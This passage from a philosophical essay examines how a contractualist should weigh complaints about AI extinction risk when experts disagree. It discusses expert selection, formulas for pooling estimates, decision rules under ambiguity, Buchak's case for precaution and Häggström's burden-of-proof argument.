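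Imagine that Ana owns a company and Ben works for one. Each has a well-being of 8 if AI development stops. They agree that there is a 4 percent chance that continuing development will kill them both, but they disagree about who will gain if they survive.

| Outcome of continuing | Ana's well-being | Ben's well-being | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0 | 0 | 4% | 4% |
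| Owners gain and workers lose | 10 | 5 | 86% | 10% |
| Workers gain and owners lose | 5 | 10 | 10% | 86% |

Continuing is worth (0.86 × 10) + (0.10 × 5), or 9.1, to Ana by her estimates, and 9.1 to Ben by his. Both prefer it to stopping, which is worth 8 to each of them. Yet their combined well-being is 16 if development stops and at most 15 if it continues. So if they both used the same probabilities, whatever those were, at least one of them would expect less than 8 from continuing. Continuing is worth only 5.3 to Ben by Ana's estimates, for instance. Ana and Ben are betting against each other about which of them will gain more, and the bet carries a 4 percent chance of death.

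Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a test for such cases in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). An option passes only if everyone involved prefers it and there is at least one set of probabilities that would lead them all to prefer it if they shared it. Ana and Ben's gamble fails because no such probabilities exist.

This limits what a contractualist can infer from hypothetical consent. Because Frick's doctors use the same odds for all the children, they can tell each child that they chose in that child's interest. A developer that relied on each person's own estimates would have to tell Ana that owners would probably gain and Ben that workers would. It could not believe both, so it would be giving at least one of them a justification that it rejected. Their hypothetical consent does not make up for this.

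Disagreement about extinction alone works differently. Suppose the only uncertainty is whether everyone dies, and everyone gains if they survive. Anyone who accepts the gamble at their own estimate of the risk would also accept it at a lower one. If everyone accepts, they would therefore all still accept at the group's lowest estimate, so unanimous agreement always passes the economists' test.

Passing the test doesn't show that the gamble is acceptable, though. Suppose Clara is healthy, with a well-being of 9, and David is seriously ill, with a well-being of 4. AI will raise both to 10 if it does not kill them. Clara thinks the risk is 1 percent, so her expected well-being from continuing is 9.9, and she accepts. David thinks the risk is 30 percent and also accepts, because his expected well-being of 7 is still above 4. If Clara shared David's estimate, her expected well-being would also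 be 7, and she would refuse. If the evidence supports his estimate, she has a complaint, even though she would have accepted the gamble on her own estimate.

Some contract theories avoid conflicting beliefs by placing people behind a veil of ignorance, where they choose principles without knowing who they are. Scanlon's test instead compares the complaints of people in known standpoints. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, explain that the veil hides facts that distinguish people from one another but need not hide facts that are true of everyone. Behind it, Ana and Ben could not each bet on their own success, because neither would know who was the owner and who was the worker. They could still know that AI threatened them both, but to learn how serious the threat was, they would have to consult the same evidence and divided experts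 as everyone else.

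## Choosing experts and combining their estimates

Expert opinion looks like a good replacement for the estimates of developers and the people they put at risk. Experts have studied the subject, and a figure taken from them would be the same for everybody, however worried or confident each person felt. A contractualist might even propose that expert opinion fixes the probability, so that the experts' estimate sets the exact weight of a complaint about extinction.

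That proposal goes too far. Suppose all the ship inspectors in a port learned their trade from a manual that understates how fast oak rots, and therefore estimate a 1 percent risk for a certain voyage. Their own records of past wrecks support 5 percent, but nobody has compared the records with the manual. The weight of the passengers' complaints should reflect the 5 percent risk, because the inspectors had the evidence for it and their agreement on 1 percent doesn't make the voyage safer. Expert opinion is evidence of how probable a harm is, and often the best evidence a layperson can get, but a whole profession can misjudge its own evidence.

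### Who is an expert on extinction

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with many true beliefs about a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. He separates a domain's primary questions, such as whether AI will kill everyone, from secondary questions about what evidence exists and what leading researchers conclude from it. Someone who is well informed only about the secondary questions is an expert in a weak sense.

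Nobody can yet show more than this weak kind of expertise on extinction from AI, because nobody has been able to check an answer to the primary question. Machine learning researchers know how the systems work, AI safety specialists know the arguments about how they might go wrong, and superforecasters know how to turn mixed evidence into probabilities. Few people know all three. A third of the AI experts in Field's survey had at most heard of the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably. The safety researchers, only about ten people, were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine learning concepts. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI researchers lack forecasting expertise and superforecasters lack AI expertise, and that no empirical basis exists for weighting one group against the other.

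### Five tests for a layperson

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that can help a layperson choose between rival experts: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually cannot check the premises of an expert's argument but may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Neither side gained this advantage in the 2023 study of AI sceptics and concerned participants. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, said in a podcast interview (*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that he had no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have brought the two sides together. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that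 comparing rebuttals works even when one side does seem to win. A smooth rebuttal shows familiarity with the issues and skill in debate, and we should expect a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who has not practised.

Counting experts would give most influence to machine learning researchers, simply because there are so many of them. But numbers matter only if the experts reached their opinions with some independence. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so that a thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own testimony. Put more exactly, a second expert's agreement is further evidence of a danger only if

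When one expert has warned of a danger, a second expert is more likely to agree if the danger is real than if there is no danger.

If a careful expert is as reliable as the safety test in the earlier example, one warning raises the probability of danger from 10 to 47 percent. A warning from a second, equally reliable expert who investigated separately raises it to 88 percent. If the second expert would have repeated the first expert's warning 90 percent of the time whether or not the danger was real, the probability stays at 47 percent.

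Few experts in the debate about AI are independent of one another. Many safety specialists have read the same few books and know one another, and many machine learning researchers share teachers and employers. Levy argues that laypeople cannot tell when such dependence is excessive, because scientists properly rely on one another's work, and how much they should do so varies by field. People who reject climate science dismiss its consensus as groupthink. A sceptic can say the same of AI safety specialists, and a safety specialist can say it of the AI industry. To judge who is right, a layperson would need much of the expertise that checking for independence was supposed to make unnecessary.

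Credentials are even less help in choosing experts. A doctorate in machine learning shows that other machine learning researchers think its holder has mastered their methods, which do not include estimating the probability of human extinction. Superforecasters earned their title by accurately forecasting events no more than two years away. The people best placed to vouch for a safety specialist are mostly other safety specialists, whose reliability is also in dispute.

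Financial interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Researchers who work for AI companies, and often own shares in them, have a similar reason to find the risk small. Safety specialists have a reason to find it large, because their jobs often depend on donors who take it seriously. Superforecasters have the least to gain from either answer, but they also have little to gain from being accurate, because nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

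Self-selection may bias estimates more than money does. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that people become AI researchers partly because they believe AI can change the world, and that someone who thinks a technology is that powerful will easily believe it could be disastrous. They add that worry about existential risk may lead people to take up forecasting, and that a high estimate has become a sign of commitment among safety specialists. These are reasons to suspect that all three groups' estimates are too high. But some selection works the other way, because a person who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has a strong reason not to build it. An interest or bias shows which way an estimate may be wrong but not by how much, so this test supports giving a group less weight but seldom ignoring it.

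### What track records show

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, people who could not have predicted AI progress in 2022 can now look up who did.

In 2025 the organisers of the 2022 tournament checked its forecasts against outcomes for the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI outcomes. Three were scores on standard tests of language models, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

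| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't establish that the domain experts are also right about extinction. The four outcomes are closely related, so they are more like one surprise than four. The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in green technology, and were less accurate as a result. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Perhaps experts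 tend to expect rapid change in whatever they study, and were more accurate about AI because it did change rapidly.

Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not consistently favour high or low estimates, so their record gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the AI experts' 3 percent when weighting complaints.

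Participants who were best at predicting one another's answers gave lower probabilities of extinction, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the original results. That may be a sign of good judgment, or it may only show that people with conventional opinions find it easier to guess what others think.

Even a much longer record might not help with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. One always reports the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Each would have to make roughly a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, for the better forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of scoring higher. Their records would look the same, but if the true risk of extinction were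 one in a million, the second forecaster's estimate would make everyone's complaint ten thousand times too strong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that one popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages forecasters to err on the high side. The rule may shape forecasters' habits, but it can't penalize them for giving extinction too low a probability, because if extinction happened, no one would be alive to score the forecast.

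Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of such forecasts in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that numbers make it possible to hold people to account by tracking who predicts AI progress accurately. This is a good reason to collect forecasts about progress, but someone who correctly predicts when powerful AI will arrive may still misjudge whether it will kill anyone. The next tournament questions, due in 2030, should reveal more about who understands the pace of progress. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and the experts 9 percent, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists.

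### Disagreement between equally informed people

If the tests do not pick out one group, several people may have an equal claim to be believed. Epistemic peers are people who are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. Philosophers disagree about what peers should do when they reach different answers.

David Christensen describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are normally reliable, but one arrives at $43 each and the other at $45. It seems clear that both should become less confident. Adam Elga holds that a person should generally give a peer's conclusion as much weight as their own, setting aside the disputed reasoning. Otherwise, people could treat the disagreement itself as evidence that the other person was the worse judge.

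Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence about a danger supports an estimate of 1 percent. One peer weighs it correctly and says 1 percent, while the other misreads it and says 25 percent. If both must move to the middle, good and bad reasoning count equally. Kelly thinks a person's belief should depend on the original evidence as well as on the disagreement, so the peer who read the evidence correctly can stay closer to 1 percent. But the peer who misread it feels just as entitled to stay close to 25 percent.

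The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third answer, on which a peer may keep a belief that is highly justified. Someone who is certain that two and two make four need not waver because a friend says five. The evidence on extinction risk is too thin to justify any estimate that highly, so under this answer neither a confident sceptic nor a confident pessimist may ignore the other.

Elga's view seems to require the two sides of the 2023 study to settle on an estimate midway between theirs, but he allows an exception. He argues that in messy disputes, such as the one over abortion, the parties disagree about so many related matters that they have little reason to regard each other as peers. The sceptics and the concerned participants likewise disagreed about how fast the world changes and how far to trust an argument with many steps. Each side could therefore doubt the other's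 judgment on this subject without being arrogant. Still, the exception is dangerously easy to abuse, and a person who applies it to everyone with a different outlook will never learn anything from them.

Someone who has to weigh complaints is often an outsider to such disputes. Kelly's advice to follow the evidence may be correct, but laypeople who can't assess the evidence can't take that advice. They can still give several experts equal weight. A developer, however, employs people who can read the research, so it should look for mistakes in the experts' reasoning before it averages their conclusions.

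### Whether the evidence supports only one estimate

Philosophers disagree about the uniqueness thesis, according to which a body of evidence supports exactly one credence in any claim. If it is true and the experts share their evidence, that evidence supports at most one of two conflicting estimates, and a complaint about extinction has one correct weight even if nobody knows what it is.

Permissivists reject the thesis and say that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they begin with different assumptions or standards. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute found that participants with higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to have higher estimates for nuclear weapons and biological threats. This suggests that people's estimates partly reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is, which facts about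 AI alone are unlikely to change.

Roger White argues against permissivism by suggesting that if the evidence permitted someone either to believe or to disbelieve a claim, that person would do no worse by taking a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random. A permissivist can reply that each person already has standards that, together with the evidence, permit only one answer for that person, and that the pill would make people violate those standards. This reply is fair, but it is hard to believe that reasonable standards could vary enough to make both 0.12 percent and 20 percent correct responses to the same facts.

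Permissivism implies that people can hold different estimates without being irrational, but not that they can settle how strong other people's complaints are by picking one. It therefore doesn't support a developer who uses the lowest reasonable estimate or a person exposed to the risk who insists on the highest. The uniqueness thesis would make the contractualist's task simpler, but that is no reason to think it true. A combined figure can be used on either view, as an approximation to the single correct credence if uniqueness is true, or as a compromise between several reasonable ones if permissivism is. The alternative is to keep the whole range of estimates.

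### Four estimates and three formulas

Suppose four equally credible experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.1, 3, 25 and 90 percent. Several formulas can pool these estimates, or combine them into one number. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by four, or 29.5 percent. With four experts, the median is halfway between the two middle estimates, or 14 percent.

The third formula uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. An estimate of 90 percent means odds of 9, and an estimate of 25 percent means odds of one third. To find the geometric mean of the odds, multiply the four figures together and take the fourth root:

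(0.001 × 0.031 × 0.333 × 9)^(1/4) ≈ 0.098.

Odds of 0.098 correspond to a probability of 0.098 ÷ 1.098, or about 8.9 percent. Odds are necessary because the geometric means of the probabilities would be 5.1 percent for extinction and 51.9 percent for survival, which add up to only 57 percent.

| Formula | Pooled estimate | Complaint, if certain death counts as 10 | What it preserves | What it loses |
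|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 29.5% | 2.95 | Sums of separate risks | The experts' shared view of how new evidence changes the odds |
| Median | 14% | 1.4 | Stability when someone gives an extreme answer | How extreme the answers are |
| Geometric mean of odds | 8.9% | 0.89 | The experts' shared view of how new evidence changes the odds | Sums of separate risks |

The complaint is more than three times as strong if the estimates are combined with the arithmetic mean as it is with the geometric mean of odds. Only the arithmetic mean makes it stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg, which has a strength of 2 on the same scale.

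The arithmetic mean is the right formula for someone who is sure that one of the four experts has the correct estimate but has no idea which. It also preserves the total when experts agree on it but disagree about the separate risks that make it up. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction through an accident at 10 percent and through deliberate misuse at 0.1 percent, and another expert reverses the figures. Both put the total at 10.1 percent. The arithmetic mean is 5.05 percent for each risk, and the two means add up to that total. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 1 percent for each risk, so adding them gives about 2.1 percent instead of 10.1 percent.

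With the arithmetic mean, however, the result depends on whether the experts pool their estimates before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose the safety test raises an alarm, and all four experts accept that an alarm is eight times as likely if the method is fatal as if it is harmless. Each expert's odds that the method is fatal then rise eightfold. The arithmetic mean rises from 29.5 to 77 percent if they pool before updating on the alarm, but only to 48 percent if they update separately and then pool. The two results would match if the average taken after the alarm gave more weight to the experts who had thought an alarm likely, but a simple average weights everyone equally. The geometric mean of odds gives 44 percent in either order.

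Extreme answers also affect the formulas differently. The most worried expert alone contributes 22.5 of the 29.5 percentage points in the arithmetic mean, while the least worried could switch from one in a thousand to one in a million with almost no effect. With the geometric mean of odds, that switch would cut the result from 8.9 to 1.7 percent. An answer of zero would reduce it to zero, so one sufficiently dogmatic expert could override all the others. If the most worried expert's estimate rose from 90 to 99.99 percent, the geometric figure would rise to 36 percent and the arithmetic mean only to 32.

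None of these changes affects the median, which is an advantage if extreme answers are careless and a drawback if they rest on knowledge the other experts lack. Adding one expert can also change the median a lot. A fifth expert who said 2 percent would lower it from 14 percent to 3, and one who said 30 percent would raise it to 25.

Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when people's uncertainty about the steps that lead to disaster spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, but the paper stresses that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 percent. In reply to readers of the online version, Bates granted that there is also a reasonable argument for simple means. That argument is strong for a contractualist who discounts complaints in proportion to probability,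 whenever the uncertainty is about what the chance really is. Suppose there is a 60 percent probability that the chance of extinction is 1 percent, and a 40 percent probability that it is 40 percent. The risk is then probably small, but the weight of each person's complaint depends on their overall probability of dying, which is 16.6 percent.

### Experts who share their sources

None of the three formulas accounts for where the estimates came from. If two experts each put the danger at 47 percent after hearing the same warning, 47 percent is a sensible pooled estimate. If each started at 10 percent and reached 47 percent after a separate warning of the kind described above, the right figure is 88 percent. All three formulas give 47 percent in both cases, because none of them can produce a result above the highest estimate.

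Copying has the opposite effect. Suppose five colleagues of the most worried expert adopt the figure of 90 percent without examining it. The arithmetic mean of the nine estimates is then 63 percent, the geometric mean of odds gives 55 percent, and the median is 90 percent. Everybody's complaint becomes much stronger even though nobody has learned anything new about AI. Five colleagues who copied the least worried expert would weaken it just as arbitrarily. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) observes that opinions are not always independently held, which makes it difficult to say how numbers should count. One could pool estimates within each group before pooling across groups, but then someone has to decide which experts belong to which group.

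Pooling has a good record on ordinary questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation, though it did not beat a simple extension of existing trends. Pooling works well when people's errors offset each other. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this happens with extinction from AI, because most forecasters may share the same biases, and averaging does not remove an error that everyone makes. Adding the language models that Kauk surveyed would not help much, for the same reason.

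The right formula for combining experts' estimates depends on why the experts disagree. If they have different evidence, they should share it before their estimates are combined. If they have the same evidence but weigh it differently, the geometric mean of odds has an advantage. When the experts agree on how much new evidence should change the odds, the combined odds change by the same factor. The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of several incompatible theories of AI is right. This is perhaps closer to the dispute between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

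### Whether pooling is forbidden aggregation

Contractualists do not let many small complaints outweigh one large one, and pooling experts' estimates can look like adding up complaints in this way. If three experts see little danger and one sees a great deal, the three may outweigh the one, much as the football viewers' annoyance would outweigh Jones's complaint if it could be added up.

Suppose the rescuers in Jones's case are unsure how much pain he is in and ask four doctors, who give different answers. The rescuers can average these answers without adding the viewers' annoyance together, because the answers are evidence about one person's burden. They still compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately. Pooled estimates of extinction risk work in the same way. They supply the *p* in each person's complaint, and a hundred more independent forecasters would add evidence about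 *p* without adding any burdens to the comparison.

The answer holds only if the experts are consulted for evidence and not as representatives of their own interests. If the television station asked its viewers how much pain Jones is in and averaged their replies, millions of people who want to see the match would be setting the weight of the complaint against letting them see it. Their number would then count against Jones, even though their replies were treated as information about the pain. A pool of AI experts in which most people own shares in AI companies would have the same defect, and so would a worldwide poll that gave everyone's estimate equal weight because everyone's life is at stake. That poll might be a fair way to make a decision, but it would be a vote. Scharding's proposal to average people's attitudes to risk is harder to defend against the charge of aggregation, because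 one person's willingness to take risks is not evidence about another person's burden.

### A number that no expert holds

An AI developer that cites the pooled estimate may be relying on a number that every expert rejects. None of the four experts in the example thinks the risk of extinction is 14 percent. Two think this figure makes people's complaints far too strong, and the other two think it makes them far too weak.

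A pooled estimate can be reasonable even if none of the experts agrees with it. If one doctor is sure that an operation will succeed and another, equally good, is sure that it will fail, a patient who cannot tell which of them is right may sensibly think it has an even chance. Neither doctor would agree, but the patient gives weight to a fact that each doctor discounts, that an equally good doctor reached the opposite conclusion. A developer could sincerely adopt a pooled estimate for the same reason. It would then avoid the dishonesty of an executive who cites the superforecasters while thinking their estimate is wrong by a factor of fifty.

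A pooled estimate is hard to explain to the people at risk, because it comes with an account of how it was calculated but not of why the risk is that high. In Frick's vaccine example, doctors can point to trials and to how the vaccine works when they explain to each child's parents why it has a one in a thousand chance of killing the child. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that a government that acts on a probability must be able to explain it to the public. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger similarly says that a policymaker will find it harder to rely on a "black box number" from strangers than on analysts who describe the mechanisms behind a decision.

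An account of the calculation can still be a partial justification if laypeople have nothing better, but the people at risk can object to the choices in it. A developer that calculated all three figures and published only the 8.9 percent would make everyone's complaint less than a third as strong as the arithmetic mean implies. People have good reason to reject a principle that allows this. They have less reason to reject one that requires someone independent of the developer to choose the experts and the formula, and explain those choices, before anyone sees the estimates.

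The people at risk can also object that a formula leaves out the reasons behind the estimates. Suppose the expert who says 90 percent has found a specific flaw in the developer's method that the other three have never examined. Averaging would include the expert's number but not the flaw, even though the developer could ask the other three to look at it. They might find a mistake in the expert's reasoning, or they might all raise their estimates to 90 percent. Until the other three have looked, the people at risk can reasonably reject the average as an answer to their complaint.

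## Ranges of probability, precaution and the burden of proof

Experts disagree about the risk, and people can object to every formula for combining their estimates, so perhaps nobody can justify a single probability of extinction to everyone at risk. A contractualist could respond by leaving the estimates out, working with a range, or assuming that the risk is high until developers show otherwise. All three responses need a rule about which estimates count, and people can reject that rule just as they can reject a rule about moving hazardous waste.

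### Rawls and uncontroversial science

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed that when citizens justify the basic rules of their society to one another, they may appeal only to common sense, generally accepted beliefs and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial" (quoted in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement*). This is meant to let people with different religions and moralities accept the grounds on which the state uses force. But *Scientific Facts and Methods in Public Reason* points out that Rawls doesn't explain when science counts as uncontroversial or why citizens should leave controversial science out.

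Every estimate of extinction risk from AI is controversial, so on a strict reading of Rawls's limit nobody may use one, and a contractualist has no *p* by which to discount complaints. A government that therefore ignored the risk would be acting as if the probability were zero, and one that gave complaints about extinction their full weight would be acting as if it were 100 percent. Both figures are at least as controversial as the estimates they replace. Complaints against delay would face the same difficulty, because forecasts of the diseases AI will cure are also controversial.

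Perhaps governments may use only the range of estimates. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* calls this quantitative hedging and cites the confidence intervals that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published for vaccine effectiveness. Hedging works well when people who dispute the exact figure agree on its limits, but here they dispute the limits too. A range that satisfied both Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy would be too wide to give a complaint any definite weight. A narrower range would exclude somebody's estimate, which would itself be controversial.

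The third possibility, that Rawls's limit does not carry over to Scanlon's theory, is the most plausible. Rawls asks when a state may legitimately coerce its citizens, while Scanlon asks what makes an act wrong. Evidence can give someone a reason to reject a principle before everybody accepts that evidence. If marine engineers disagree about a new method of detecting rot, a shipowner is still not entitled to ignore a survey that found rot using that method.

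However, a halt to AI development would need laws, so the limit might still apply to governments. *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?* discusses a similar difficulty in the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments relied on evidence that changed quickly and that most people could not assess. Governments could not wait for the controversy to end then, and they cannot with AI, because doing nothing is also a policy.

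Philosophers who share Rawls's aim can use a less demanding test, which is whether a reason is accessible. A reason is accessible if others can assess it by shared standards, even if they reject it. This test suits estimates of AI risk better than a ban on controversial claims. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains, followers of Rawls expect people to disagree even when they reason normally under fairly good conditions. A disputed estimate can therefore count, but one given without reasons to assess probably should not.

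### Deciding with a set of probabilities

Someone who cannot settle on one probability can keep a set of them. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a person who hears different chances of hot weather from different forecasters and does not simply average them. Decision theorists call this ambiguity and have proposed several rules for acting under it.

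Take a range from 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' median in 2022, to 25 percent, the median at the February 2026 summit. The two groups answered different questions, so the range serves only to illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose a healthy person has a well-being of 10 if AI development stops, and either 10 or 0 if it continues. Continuing is worth 9.962 to that person at the lowest estimate and 7.5 at the highest. A rule called alpha-maximin combines the two values:

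value = *α* × (highest expected value) + (1 − *α*) × (lowest expected value).

The number *α* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for people who dislike ambiguity more. If it is 0, only the worst estimate matters. If it is 0.5, both ends of the range get equal weight:

0.5 × 9.962 + 0.5 × 7.5 = 8.731.

The person's complaint is then 10 − 8.731, or about 1.27, the same as if the risk were known to be about 12.7 percent.

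| Estimate used | Equivalent risk | Complaint, if certain death counts as 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in the range | 0.38% | 0.04 |
| Equal weight to both ends | 12.7% | 1.27 |
| Three-quarters of the weight on the highest | 18.8% | 1.88 |
| Highest in the range | 25% | 2.5 |

Only the last figure exceeds the complaint about a paralysed leg, which is 2.

Giving equal weight to both ends of the range differs from pooling the experts' estimates, because the estimates in between have no effect. A hundred more experts who said 1 percent would leave all four complaints unchanged. One more who said 90 percent would raise the complaint from 2.5 to 9 under the worst-estimate rule and from 1.27 to about 4.5 under the equal-weight rule. One more who said zero would lower the equal-weight figure only to 1.25. The size of the complaint therefore depends almost entirely on who qualifies for the top of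 the range.

Another rule, maximality, ranks one option above another only if it is better on every probability in the set. According to a *Summary* of Andreas Mogensen's paper *Maximal Cluelessness*, the rule is appealing because it does not impose a preference between options that are not comparable. Suppose the strongest complaint against stopping AI is worth 1. Continuing then looks better at 0.38 percent and stopping looks better at 25 percent, so the rule ranks neither above the other. If developers may do whatever the rule does not forbid, they may continue, just as they could if the lowest estimate set the discount. People exposed to the risk have good reason to object to that.

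Sometimes people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* suggests that AI may raise problems of this kind, and describes the temptation to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. For a healthy person, that option is stopping AI development. But for a patient who will die without a treatment that only AI could produce, the worst outcome is death either way, so the rule does not help the patient choose.

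### Buchak's case for caution on behalf of others

Alpha measures an attitude, and people's attitudes vary. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) proposes that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. If even the most cautious reasonable person would accept a risk, nobody can reasonably complain that it was too great. If we know that someone is less cautious than this, we may use their own attitude instead. Like Scanlon's test, the argument depends on what people could reasonably reject.

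Buchak compares two climate policies. An industrious policy carries a 5 percent chance of severe warming, and a precautionary one reduces the chance to 1 percent. Severe warming would be worth −10,000 to future people under either policy. If it does not happen, the industrious policy is worth 500 to them and the precautionary one 0. Someone who weights outcomes by their probabilities values the industrious policy at −25 and the precautionary one at −100, and so prefers the industrious one. A cautious person might give severe warming more weight than its probability, 12 percent instead of 5 under the industrious policy and 2.5 percent instead of 1 under the precautionary one. The policies are then worth −760 and −250, so the precautionary one is better. Buchak considers this caution reasonable, and since nobody knows how cautious future people will be, concludes that policymakers should adopt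 the precautionary policy.

Buchak admits that the principle lets people complain that a choice made for them was too risky but not that it was too safe. Buchak has no explanation for this asymmetry beyond its fit with ordinary judgments. For example, a carpool driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them, but does not need permission to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

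Buchak argues that caring about the worse half of the possible outcomes five times as much as the better half is near the limit of reasonable caution, and that caring only about the very worst outcome is beyond it. The weighting in the climate example is close to that limit, but it would only roughly double a healthy person's complaint about extinction, from 2.5 to 5.1 at a 25 percent risk and from 0.04 to 0.09 at 0.38 percent. A developer that assumed everyone was this cautious would still need to know which risk estimate to use.

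### The further step from attitudes to probabilities

Buchak requires the probabilities themselves to be reasonable, but leaves open what a group should do when its members disagree about them. Buchak does not extend the principle to say that a developer who does not know which estimate is right should use the highest reasonable one. Still, Buchak suggests that precaution will often follow, because if the risk exceeds a certain threshold according to many models or people, only someone prepared to rely on the most optimistic predictions could ignore it.

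The step is hard to justify because, as Buchak's own account shows, attitudes to risk differ from probabilities. People who argue about probabilities can hope to agree on what the evidence supports, but they are unlikely ever to agree on one attitude to risk. People also have some say over how cautious to be with their own lives, but none over how dangerous AI is.

In *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Stefánsson (2019) takes a more limited step in the same direction. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another has either two heads or two tails. Many people would rather bet on the fair coin, although they are equally confident of heads with either coin. Stefánsson treats this dislike of unknown chances as a form of risk aversion, and argues that anyone who accepts Buchak's reasons for assuming caution should accept this kind too. That would support a lower *α*, but it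 wouldn't support deferring to whoever is most alarmed, because Stefánsson sets aside people's own beliefs about what serves their interests.

Even the limited step is open to dispute. Suppose a woman will die if a coin lands heads, and she can choose which of the two coins to toss. On her evidence, she has an even chance of survival with either, so she would not improve her prospects by giving something up to toss the fair one. *Can Imprecise Probabilities Be Practically Motivated?* challenges the idea that ambiguity aversion is desirable. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that extra concern for bad outcomes is a better basis for precaution than pessimism about unknown probabilities. On that view, someone who wants more protection against extinction should give more weight to dying without changing the probability estimate.

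Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (*The Monist*), also object to the original principle. They ask why anyone other than an elected representative or legal proxy should adopt other people's attitudes to risk, if those attitudes express only a personal view of how to pursue one's goals. They also find no good reason to favour the cautious. A decision-maker could use the average of the reasonable attitudes, or rank one option above another only when it ranks higher under every reasonable attitude. The second alternative resembles maximality and would leave many choices about AI undecided.

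Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think another principle better explains why caution seems right. Suppose a lead hiker is deciding whether to keep climbing in bad weather for the sake of a view, and cannot consult the others on the rope. The leader should turn back, but perhaps only because people should avoid exposing others to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This principle would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is, and why it is fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its cash value. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that such a duty fits these intuitions more naturally, not that it exists.

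A duty of this kind would count directly against AI developers, since hardly anyone has consented to the risk. But the duty applies only to *significant* risks, so someone still has to estimate how large the risk is.

### Häggström on the burden of proof

One answer is to make developers produce the evidence. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi approaching a bridge that is opening for a ship. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström concedes that a new AI model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but thinks its developer has even more reason for restraint than the driver, because vastly more lives are at stake, nobody has a reliable figure for the risk, and the developer, unlike the driver, has not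 asked the people it would put at risk.

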